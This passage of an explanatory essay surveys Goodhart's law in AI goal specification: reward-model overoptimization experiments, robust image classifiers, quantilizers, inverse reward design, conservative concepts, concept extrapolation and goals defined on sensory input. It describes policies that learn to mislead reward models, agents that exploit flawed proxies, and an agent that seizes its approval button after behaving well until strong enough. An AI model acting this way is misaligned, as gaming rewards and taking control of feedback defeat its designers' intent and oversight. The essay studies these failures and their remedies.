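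Their gold model was gpt-oss-120b, a language model that reasons before it gives a score. They trained proxies with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, some of which also reasoned. As before, every policy trained with a non-reasoning proxy ended with high scores from its proxy and poor ones from the gold model. Larger proxies delayed this but didn't prevent it, and neither did a penalty for moving away from the original policy.

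With the reasoning proxies, the gold score kept climbing, but the curves alone were misleading. Liu and colleagues read more than a hundred outputs from one of these policies and found that it consistently produced text that misled the gold model and did not do what the user had asked. The same text also misled a different model. On the creative-writing part of a public benchmark, the policy beat the baseline system about 90% of the time.

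V fell while the gold score rose, so the gold model had also become a proxy used outside its range. A gold score curve that never turns down is therefore weak evidence that a proxy is safe to optimize, unless someone also reads the outputs.

The results of the two 2026 studies seem to conflict, since reasoning raised the gold score in Liu and colleagues' experiment and usually lowered it in Raychev and colleagues'. A difference in training may explain this. Liu and colleagues first taught their reasoning proxies to imitate the gold model's written reasoning. Without this step, the policies failed much as they did with the other proxies. Raychev and colleagues' proxies had no such reasoning to imitate, because their gold model gives its verdict immediately. In both studies, the proxy that worked most like the gold model produced the highest gold scores, so those scores may partly measure resemblance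 between models rather than the quality of the answers.

Raychev and colleagues take this possibility seriously. Their gold model matched the Reddit votes on 79% of human-written pairs, but that does not show that it is accurate on the very different stories a policy writes late in training. In one setting, 94% of the outputs from the best-rated stage of training opened with the same line. When they used another model to compare the two kinds of policy, it chose the one trained on immediate verdicts in 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance.

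### Questions without an answer

Comparing a proxy's scores with a gold model's can show where the two stop correlating. But because the gold model gives every text a score, the comparison cannot identify cases where nobody could say how good an answer is, even with all the facts.

The usual ways of preparing the data also hide unclear cases. Gao and colleagues marked whichever answer had the higher gold score as better, however small the difference. Aouad and colleagues did the same in their main experiment and broke exact ties at random. Raychev and colleagues discarded pairs when a proxy's verdict changed with the order of the stories. These choices are sensible for training, and a verdict that depends on the order may only reflect a bias in the proxy. But if two stories were good in ways that people couldn't compare, the pair would either be recorded with a winner or left out of the data.

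Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, give a condition that helps to explain the limitation. They consider the argument that almost any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. They take no position on whether this conclusion is true, but ask what conditions a model environment must meet to inform the argument. Their first condition is that concepts crucial to human preferences, such as "humans", "happy" and "harm", must not be primitive in the environment. An environment with two actions labelled "help" and "harm" would fail, because the argument starts from the difficulty of defining such concepts in more basic terms.

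The same condition makes sense for testing whether a concept breaks down. In Karwowski and colleagues' grids, the true reward of each state is a number in a table, so V has a value in every state. The language-model experiments come closer, because a text is made of words rather than labelled benefits and harms. But the quality of a text is still primitive in these experiments, because it is defined as the gold model's score.

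Primitive concepts do have advantages. *CriticHack* (2026) trains robots on learned visual rewards in a simulator, with tasks that depend on an object's position or colour. The simulator records both exactly and independently of the reward. These records show that the robots' overall success rose while one kind of mistake became more common, which a single gold score could easily have hidden. However, such an experiment can't reveal a case in which it is unclear which object is the right one, because the simulator always defines one object as correct.

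Kovarik and colleagues list further conditions, including that the environment must let an agent alter or dismantle almost anything and must contain outcomes that represent extinction. They would also like experts to be able to find near-optimal strategies and prove that they are near-optimal, which is possible in simple toy problems but not in the real world. An environment rich enough for the concept "person" to stop applying would probably be too complicated for such proofs, although Kovarik and colleagues accept that it could still be useful for experiments.

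### Optimizing a picture until it is a dog

Experiments on image classifiers offer a more hopeful result. If a program changes a picture to raise an ordinary classifier's score for "dog", the change is usually too small to see. But with a classifier trained to resist such changes, the same procedure produces recognizable dogs. Some people conclude that an agent with a robust enough concept of diamond would make real diamonds by maximizing its score for "diamond".

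The experiments support the claim about pictures. A robust classifier is trained on the worst small alteration of each picture instead of the picture itself. *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (2019) compares an ordinary classifier with two kinds of robust one. Large changes that push a picture toward a chosen class make it look like that class when guided by either robust classifier, but not when guided by the ordinary one. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) likewise describes the changes made with non-robust classifiers as imperceptible and meaningless. *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (2025) produces images of many subjects by optimizing them against models trained to recognize pictures, not to generate them.

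The best-known results come from a search that stays close to familiar pictures. In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) start from a random blur with the same average colours and patterns as real photographs of dogs, then search for the picture with the highest dog score within a fixed distance of it. This search is limited, unlike the optimization that worries people about a diamond maximizer. The results show that the score is a good guide near ordinary dogs, but not what the highest-scoring of all possible pictures would look like.

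Signs of Goodhart's law appear even within that distance. The Inception Score, a standard measure of image quality, depends on how confidently another classifier recognizes the images. Santurkar and colleagues' images scored 259, against 233 for BigGAN, then a leading image generator. But on a second measure, which compares the statistics of the images with those of real photographs, they scored 36.0 against BigGAN's 7.4, where lower is better. The researchers explain that their images are essentially adversarial examples, which tend to make other classifiers overconfident too.

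The classifier behind these pictures identified only 45% of test photographs correctly, so its robustness mattered more than its accuracy. But robust training does not guarantee that a classifier learns the right concept. One of Santurkar and colleagues' robust classifiers for horses and zebras had apparently learned to rely on the background, and raising its zebra score did not turn a horse into a convincing zebra.

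These experiments come closer to meeting Kovarik and colleagues' first condition than experiments with gold models do. The environment consists of pixels, nothing in it is labelled "dog", and people decide what they see. If a picture showed something halfway between a dog and a fox, they could say that it wasn't clearly a dog or clearly not one. An experimenter could let the search move further from ordinary photographs and record how often viewers chose "unclear". This would still test only a concept of what dogs look like, whereas a diamond maximizer would also need to tell diamonds from pictures of diamonds.

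### Experiments on a changing ontology

None of the experiments above puts an agent through an ontological crisis. In Gao and colleagues' set-up, the policy may come to represent language differently as it learns, but the proxy's only input is the finished text, so it can still score that text. Karwowski and colleagues' agents work with a fixed list of states. De Blanc's corridor grows from four places to five, but he specified both models himself rather than having an agent learn the second from experience.

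A direct test would need a goal that refers to something inside the agent's own model. Researchers could train an agent in a simulated version of the factory with the red cubes, find the feature it uses for "rube", and define its reward by that feature. They could then have it learn about metals from recorded data, without acting, and check whether the old feature had remained, split in two or disappeared. If the feature had split, a choice between a red cube containing vanadium and a blue egg containing palladium would show which part the agent now pursued.

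## Which remedies work against which failure

A designer can reduce the risk of extremal Goodhart by keeping the agent close to states where people have seen the proxy work. To handle an ontological crisis, the designer needs a way to decide what the goal refers to in the agent's new model. Most proposed methods aim at one of these tasks, but several are somewhat relevant to the other.

### Quantilizers

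A quantilizer picks at random among high-scoring actions that somebody might ordinarily take. Jessica Taylor devised the method at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI safety. The designer supplies a trusted distribution P, such as the probability that a person in the agent's position would take each action. The quantilizer ranks the actions by U, keeps the top-ranked ones that together make up a fraction f of P's probability, and draws one of them in proportion to P. It imitates the person when f is 1, and as f shrinks it approaches a maximizer that can choose only actions the person might have taken.

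This limits the damage even if nobody knows which actions are dangerous. Let e(a) be the amount by which U overestimates V for action a, or zero if it doesn't, and suppose the average of e under P is at most c.

1. The actions that the quantilizer keeps have a total probability of f under P. Dividing by f makes their probabilities add up to 1, so the quantilizer takes any action a with probability at most P(a)/f.
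2. The expected overestimation is therefore at most Σ (P(a)/f)·e(a), which equals (1/f)·Σ P(a)·e(a).
3. That sum is the average of e under P, so the expected overestimation is at most c/f.

If c = 0.01 and f = 0.05, the bound c/f is 0.2. Overestimation reaches this bound when all of it is in the top 5% of actions. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a designer can instead choose the largest overestimation she would accept, r, and set f = c/r. For r = 0.1, she keeps the top 10%. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which summarizes Taylor's results, quantilizing is the best strategy that respects this kind of limit.

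The bound doesn't guarantee that a quantilizer does better than the person it imitates. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a program that can give one of three answers. It normally gives the first two 49% of the time each and the third 2% of the time. The answers have V values of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and U values of 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so a program that maximizes U always gives the third and worst answer.

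| f | Answers it gives | Expected V |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All three, as usual | 0.74 |
| 0.51 | The first 96% of the time, the third 4% | 0.88 |
| 0.05 | The first 60% of the time, the third 40% | 0.70 |
| 0.02 | The third | 0.40 |

At f = 0.05 the quantilizer is slightly worse than the unmodified program. The best f is 0.51, but a designer would need to know V to find it. Demski and Garrabrant worry that a designer who keeps lowering f will see performance improve until the system fails, possibly without warning.

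There is some reason to think a good setting usually exists. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies an agent that maximizes λ times the expected U, minus a penalty for moving away from harmless default behaviour. Under the paper's assumptions, an agent without the penalty causes a catastrophe unless U contains an enormous amount of information about V. But the paper also proves that, however little information the designer can supply, some proxy and some positive λ do better than the default behaviour, though the proof doesn't identify them. The catastrophe result assumes that the values of different outcomes, or of different clusters of outcomes, are independent, so that learning about one reveals nothing about the others.

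A trusted distribution can prevent the failure in one of their examples, where an agent maintains the software of an electricity grid and tries to minimize the number of outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. Human engineers would hardly ever do that, and a quantilizer with f = 0.05 that uses their behavior as its trusted distribution would do it at most 20 times as often as they do.

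The bound also depends on how the designer measures c. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that if she knows only that U is 0.01 too high on average, with underestimates offsetting overestimates, the guarantee depends on m, the most by which V can exceed U. The expected overestimation can then be as high as 0.01/f + m(1 − f)/f. With f = 0.05 and m = 0.1, that is 2.1 instead of 0.2. If m has no limit, the possible loss has no limit either, and only imitation offers a guarantee.

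MIRI also notes that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. This is probably because the limits multiply with each choice. An agent that makes ten independent choices, each from the top 5%, can produce a particular sequence about ten trillion (20¹⁰) times as often as the person would. The designer can avoid this by applying the method once to whole plans, but then she needs a trusted distribution over plans.

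A quantilizer might also build a maximizer to do its work. MIRI answers that P can make this very improbable, since people rarely build such machines. Demski and Garrabrant are less reassured, because a quantilizer has no special reason to keep quantilizing when it improves itself or builds a successor. Both points are reasonable, because P can make building a maximizer unlikely but doesn't give the agent a preference for caution.

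P is of little use in an ontological crisis. In the factory example, an assay finds vanadium in 5 of the 50 red cubes. P describes what workers usually do, and the workers never knew about the metal. With the same P and the same f, one quantilizer could rank their actions by the number of red cubes and another by the number of cubes with palladium. The bound doesn't show which ranking is better, because c measures the distance between U and V, and people have yet to decide what V is. Until they do, P still keeps both quantilizers from doing anything drastic, such as filling the factory with vanadium cubes.

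### Inverse reward design

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017 that an agent should treat the reward it receives from its designer as evidence about the reward she intended. This method is called inverse reward design. If r is a possible intended reward, Bayes' rule gives

P(r | U) ∝ P(U | r) · P(r).

P(U | r) is high if an agent that optimized U in the training environment would score well according to r. This assumes that designers choose a reward that works in the situations they have in mind.

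In the standard example, a designer wants a robot to reach a pot of gold and forgets that it may encounter lava. Suppose the gold is worth 10, each step costs 1, and U gives lava a value of 0. The direct route takes 6 steps and crosses two squares of lava, while the detour takes 9 steps and crosses none. Under U, the direct route is worth 4 and the detour 1. But the training environment had no lava, so an intended value of −5 per square explains the designer's choice of U just as well as 0 does. With that value, the direct route is worth −6 and the detour is still worth 1. A robot that judges each route by its worst plausible value therefore takes the detour.

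The same rule settles both of the factory's choices. If the reward may refer to red objects or to cubes, the worst-case count is 50 for painting the eggs and 60 for making ten more rubes, so the agent makes rubes. After the assay, when the reward may refer to red objects or to palladium, the worst-case count is 45 for making ten vanadium cubes and 50 for making five palladium cubes, so the agent makes palladium cubes. Unlike P, the method gives some guidance after a change of model.

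Caution based on uncertainty about the reward works only if the agent has a feature for whatever the designer forgot. A robot that cannot tell lava from dirt cannot be uncertain about the value of lava separately from that of dirt. The agent will also be cautious about new things that are harmless. If laser surgery never occurred in the training data, some candidate reward function may assign lasers a very low value, and the agent will keep using the scalpel. A stronger prior against such candidates would help, but the designer would then have to anticipate which new things are harmless.

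Inverse reward design also faces a difficulty in principle, because it tries to infer what the designer intended, and she may never have had an intention about a distinction that only appears after an ontological crisis. The worst-case rule can still find a plan that is acceptable under every candidate reward function. If no such plan exists, more inference from the old reward won't help.

### Conservative concepts

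Yudkowsky, who devised the diamond maximizer, proposed that an agent learn narrower concepts. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* illustrates this with a concept that includes 3, 5, 13 and 19 but not 4, 14 or 28. The simplest rule that fits is "odd numbers", which also covers −1 and 9⁹⁹⁹. "Odd numbers from 3 to 19" is almost as simple and covers only nine numbers, while "primes from 3 to 19" covers seven. A list of the four known examples would be narrower, but it isn't a simple rule and would never allow anything new.

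For example, an agent might see five burritos and five other objects, and have to make a sixth burrito that is safe to eat. The simplest rule that separates the two groups may allow botulinum toxin, because none of the other objects contained any. If the designer adds a burrito with botulinum toxin as a negative example, the agent may still allow ricin, and if she adds one with ricin, it may still allow radioactive iodine. A narrow concept can exclude all three because the five good burritos contained none of them, even if the designer never thought of them.

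The concept has to describe burritos rather than pictures of burritos, since a poisoned burrito can look the same as a safe one. Arbital also proposes making the agent's plans conservative. The agent would buy ingredients and cook them instead of building a burrito with nanomachines, or at least report any unusual step to the user before taking it.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2016) doubted that designers need special methods to make an agent conservative. He distinguished two ways of defining the task. The designer might rely on the agent to extend "burrito" to new cases as she would, which he considered hopeless. Or she might define a burrito as whatever a certain judge would accept given enough time, where the judge is a process she can run. Any agent that can learn the concept "definitely a burrito" can then use it to earn a high reward, so it will become conservative without special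 help.

Yudkowsky asked whether this judge was a machine that the agent could neither seize nor fool with a poison its builders had never heard of. Christiano replied that the judge might need to be only modestly more capable than the agent. If it checks 1% of the burritos, it can spend 50 times as much computation on each as the agent did and increase total computation by only half. He said the biggest open problem in his approach was finding a strategy by which such a judge wins. His objection therefore moves the difficulty from the concept to the judge. Whether that is progress depends on how hard it is to recognize a bad burrito compared with making one.

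Christiano also suggested a simpler rule, under which the agent makes the thing most likely to be a burrito rather than the most burrito-like thing. Yudkowsky thought this could still lead to an extreme. If the negative examples are stale, the agent may remove every trace of staleness and then go further in the same direction. Or it may model the people who judge burritos and produce a strange object that makes them absolutely certain it is a burrito. He conceded that an agent with enough hypotheses, including "a burrito can be too fresh", might avoid this.

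Narrow concepts therefore offer some protection against extremal Goodhart, but Arbital warns that a strong enough optimizer may find a dangerous case even inside a narrow boundary. In an ontological crisis, narrow concepts settle unclear cases by accident. The narrowest simple concept of a rube includes the 5 vanadium cubes if the designer labelled them as rubes and excludes them if they arrived later, although nobody has decided in either case whether the metal matters.

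Excluding unclear cases is also safe only when the agent is trying to produce instances of the concept. If its goal is to avoid harming people, a narrow concept of a person is dangerous, because anyone unlike the known examples loses protection. Such an agent should use a broad concept instead.

### Preserving the distribution of features

Armstrong's alternative is to let an agent raise U as long as the results resemble past successes in other respects. A simple version maximizes

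U(s) + α·log Q(s),

where Q(s) is the probability of the features of s among the examples, and α sets the strength of the penalty for unusual outcomes.

In the surgery example, let U be minus the number of remaining cancer cells in thousands, which is −1,000 for the scalpel, −1 for the laser and 0 for the acid. Suppose the other features of the outcome, such as whether the patient survives, have a Q of 0.5 for the scalpel, 0.1 for the laser and one in a million for the acid. With natural logarithms and α = 1, the laser scores −3.3, the acid −13.8 and the scalpel about −1,001. The laser scores highest for any α between about 0.09 and 620. The system uses the acid below that range and the scalpel above it.

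These numbers are invented, and a different scale for U would shift the range. But they illustrate why Armstrong prefers this method to quantilizers. People can say which features on a list matter, but they have little basis for choosing f.

However, the system also preserves features nobody wants. Patients whose operations succeed are more likely to develop dementia, because they live longer. They complain more about pain, because patients whose operations fail have more serious problems to complain about. They also pay more taxes and thank the surgeon more often. A system that keeps all these features would cause some pain, avoid reducing the risk of dementia, and urge patients to thank it and file their tax returns.

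Armstrong suggests that people tell the system which features it may change. For example, they could describe an operation better than any in the records, with no pain and a quick discharge from hospital. The system would then reduce pain, but only until other features began to break down. Freedom from pain usually accompanies a good life, so the system should stop well before it keeps patients permanently drugged.

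The strict version has trouble even with time, because every action after training has a later date than any example. The designer has to explicitly exempt the date and anything else that should be free to vary. If all the people in the examples happen to share some trait, the system also penalizes states that contain people without it.

The method is promising against extremal Goodhart, provided the model contains the important features. It works less well with a new ontology. If the factory tested 50 of its old rubes, found palladium in 45, and had the agent preserve that proportion, the agent would aim for one vanadium cube in ten. That would probably suit neither a customer who wants palladium nor one who wants as many red cubes as possible.

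### Extending a concept and asking people to choose

Concept extrapolation, which Armstrong developed with colleagues at the company Aligned AI, addresses goals that become ambiguous when features that used to occur together no longer do. The agent produces several versions of its goal, and people choose among them. Franklin and colleagues define the aim as extending a concept to new conditions while preserving as much of its meaning as possible.

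One of their examples is a program that seemed to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays. It had learned to detect chest drains, which treat the condition, so it was useless for diagnosis. If the designers also had unlabelled X-rays that showed a collapsed lung or a drain but not both, they could train two classifiers that agree on all the labelled images and disagree on these. A doctor would immediately know which classifier to keep.

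The unlabelled images matter because any picture has far too many features to consider separately. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong describes images with one handwritten digit above another. In the labelled images, either both digits are 0 or both are 1. People see two features, the upper digit and the lower one, but each curve of each digit could also be used to classify the images. If the unlabelled images include a 0 above a 1, they show that the two digits can vary independently, whereas images of digits made of mismatched halves would make different features useful.

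This method works well for the assay, where the new information shows which features have separated. It works less well for extremal Goodhart, because there may be no red eggs to observe until the agent has painted some. The agent then has to generate the unusual cases from its model before it acts, so the method is only as good as that model.

If nobody is available to choose, Armstrong suggests combining the candidates with diminishing returns, for instance by adding their logarithms. He notes that most ways of trading art against human lives leave a world that contains both. But this rule is less cautious than it sounds. Adding the logarithms of two counts ranks plans by the product of the counts. Painting the eggs gives 100 × 50 = 5,000, while making ten more rubes gives only 60 × 60 = 3,600, so the agent would paint the eggs, whereas under the worst-case rule it would make the rubes.

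Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, raised a harder case. Suppose one version of a goal is that his bank balance should be high, and another is that it should be high until the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length and low afterwards. Past that length the two versions are opposites, so no combination satisfies both. Armstrong agreed that his rule can't handle strictly opposed goals and called it a placeholder. He would discard the second version because nothing in Filan's behaviour suggests it. That seems right, but it means the method relies on a judgement about which extensions are worth considering.

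People can also choose badly. Someone who fully understands the collapsed lung may have no view about imperfect copies of brains, and asking her repeatedly won't give her one. An agent's description of the options may influence her answer, and Armstrong recommends that the agent treat people's replies as noisy and biased evidence. Demski and Garrabrant describe an extreme version, in which an agent gives people a drug that makes them want only the drug, because that preference is easy to satisfy. Even so, concept extrapolation is the only one of these methods in which the agent asks people what a new distinction means for their goal.

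### Tests of limited selection and caution

Recent experiments have mostly tested ways of limiting selection. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) examines robots controlled by a model that proposes several actions, which a second model scores. Taking the highest-scoring action favours actions that the second model overrates. The experimenters instead drew at random from 75 candidates, making higher-scoring ones more likely to be chosen, much as a quantilizer does. Without any selection, the robots completed 43.8% of tasks safely. The better settings raised this by 8 or 9 points, but the setting that favoured high scores least lost most of the gain. No setting was best on both safety and success for every kind of error, and the paper calls the improvement modest.

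In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) found that a penalty for unfamiliar answers had a larger effect. They trained a small network to predict the internal features that a reward model computes for typical answers. The network predicts poorly when an answer is unusual, so they subtracted a multiple of its error from the reward. A language model then generated up to 512 answers to each question, and only the highest-scoring one counted. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best number of generated answers, then at 512.

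| Questions | Reward alone | Penalty alone | Reward and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic | 79.3, then 71.5 | 81.3, then 80.3 | 82.6, then 81.1 |
| Harder mathematics | 11.5, then 8.5 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 12.3, then 10.1 |
| Mixed hard reasoning | 17.3, then 1.7 | 22.9, then 22.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |

The network had seen only answers to the arithmetic questions, and on those questions the combination nearly eliminated the decline. On the other two sets, ignoring the reward gave the best results, which suggests that the reward was misleading there and that the penalty only partly corrected for it. Some of the benefit may come from formatting. In one example that Yu and colleagues analyse, a correct answer in the required format rose from 976th of 1,000 to first.

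Their experiment also shows how a detector of unfamiliar cases can fail. Networks that predicted the features more accurately were worse at preventing the decline, because they also predicted the features of unusual answers well. Such a detector would not react to the assay either, since a red cube that turns out to contain vanadium looks as familiar as before.

Carey ran the main older test of quantilizers themselves, using three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed proxies. A maximizer exploited each proxy. A car rewarded for moving right stayed on the right-hand hill instead of driving to the finish. A hopping robot rewarded for leaning forward fell over. In a pinball game, the program trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it scored indefinitely.

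In Carey's experiments, quantilizers that learned from human play did better than the maximizer in all three tasks. They were clearly better than plain imitation only in the hopping task, and only when they imitated the top 1% of attempts. In the other two tasks they did somewhat worse than plain imitation. Only pinball met the conditions for the theoretical guarantee, which limits losses but does not ensure improvement on the demonstrations.

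To test concept extrapolation, Armstrong's group built a benchmark from captioned pictures of faces, in which a program has to produce one classifier for the expression and another for the caption. He reports that fairly standard training methods can do this. He also hoped to apply them to CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is always at the right-hand end during training. Agents trained on it learn to run to the right, and they ignore the coin when somebody moves it. These tests concern features that already exist in the data, so they don't show whether the method can follow a goal through a change of ontology.

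### Goals defined on sensory input

A designer can avoid ontological crises by defining the goal on the agent's inputs, which keep their meaning in any model. But as de Blanc objected, the input is then a proxy that the agent may manipulate. Demski and Garrabrant imagine programmers who press a button whenever an agent does something they like. The agent can score higher by taking control of the button, which is called wireheading, than by working out what the programmers want. It may behave well until it is strong enough to take control. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that this could be extremal Goodhart, because ordinary actions leave the button alone while the highest-scoring ones don't, or causal Goodhart, because seizing the button breaks its link with the programmers' approval.

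Replacing the button with a box inside the agent that issues rewards doesn't help if the agent's goal is still high output from the box. The agent can instead predict the outcome of each plan before acting and have the box, as it is now, evaluate that prediction. The box will then give a low score to a plan for tampering with it, unless the tampering produces outcomes that the box rates highly.

That change removes one incentive, but the designer still has to decide what the box evaluates. If it evaluates predicted camera images, the agent can hold a picture in front of the camera. If it evaluates predicted states of the world, it needs a model in which those states have a meaning, and they can again lose that meaning when the ontology changes.

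Feedback from several sources makes the trade-off less severe. Demski and Garrabrant describe a proposal in which the agent learns the value of a state partly from feedback it receives in other states. If a picture is taped over a camera's lens, other observations can then show that the camera's image is false. This works as long as the agent cannot corrupt most of its sources, an assumption that becomes less plausible as the agent becomes more capable.

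Armstrong hopes that an agent can use its own model to recognize the difference. The reading about the input will always fit the training data best, since the input is what the designer recorded. For an agent trained on videos of happy people, that reading is "make such videos". But he expects "make actual people happy" to be among the next-best readings for any agent with a good model of the world, far ahead of readings about stock prices or the moons of Jupiter. If so, the designer could exclude the reading about videos and get close to what she wants. Armstrong calls this a strong belief and says he hasn't proved it.

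### Becoming cautious when a reward splinters

Limits such as f or α are equally strict in ordinary and unusual situations. Armstrong instead proposes that an agent become cautious when its reward splinters, and more cautious the more the natural versions of the reward differ. The agent could ask for guidance, or choose a plan that does well under all the versions, as in inverse reward design.

Checking for disagreement between features that matched in training can cover both failures, because an agent that models colour, shape and metal separately would notice a disagreement before it painted the eggs and again after the assay. It could also detect wireheading if it models an object's colour separately from the colour its camera reports. The two always matched in training, so a plan that makes them differ leaves the reward ambiguous.

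Too much caution would make the agent useless. Filan asked Armstrong whether splintering is always happening, since the blockchain grows every day, and Armstrong said yes. An agent that stopped for every new feature would never act, so it has to judge which disagreements matter to people. Pausing can also do harm, for example in the middle of an operation.

Missed cases are more dangerous. Holtman's warning that measures of uncertainty won't catch every bad situation applies here too, and it is hard to answer because these measures compare possibilities that the agent already represents. A machine with only a colour sensor has no second reading of "rube" to compare with the first. Even an agent with the right features may have learned only one reading, such as the happiness score that treats smiling robots like smiling humans. It won't be uncertain about that reading unless it deliberately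 looks for alternatives.

Sometimes all the natural readings agree and are wrong. One reader of Armstrong's proposal imagined that the factory's manager keeps a rube and a blegg in a display case for visitors. They have the colour, shape, texture and metal of ordinary objects that belong in the bins, so the reward doesn't splinter and the agent has no reason to hesitate before emptying the case. The agent would need an exception for these two particular objects to leave them alone, and Armstrong's definition excludes such a reading as unnatural.
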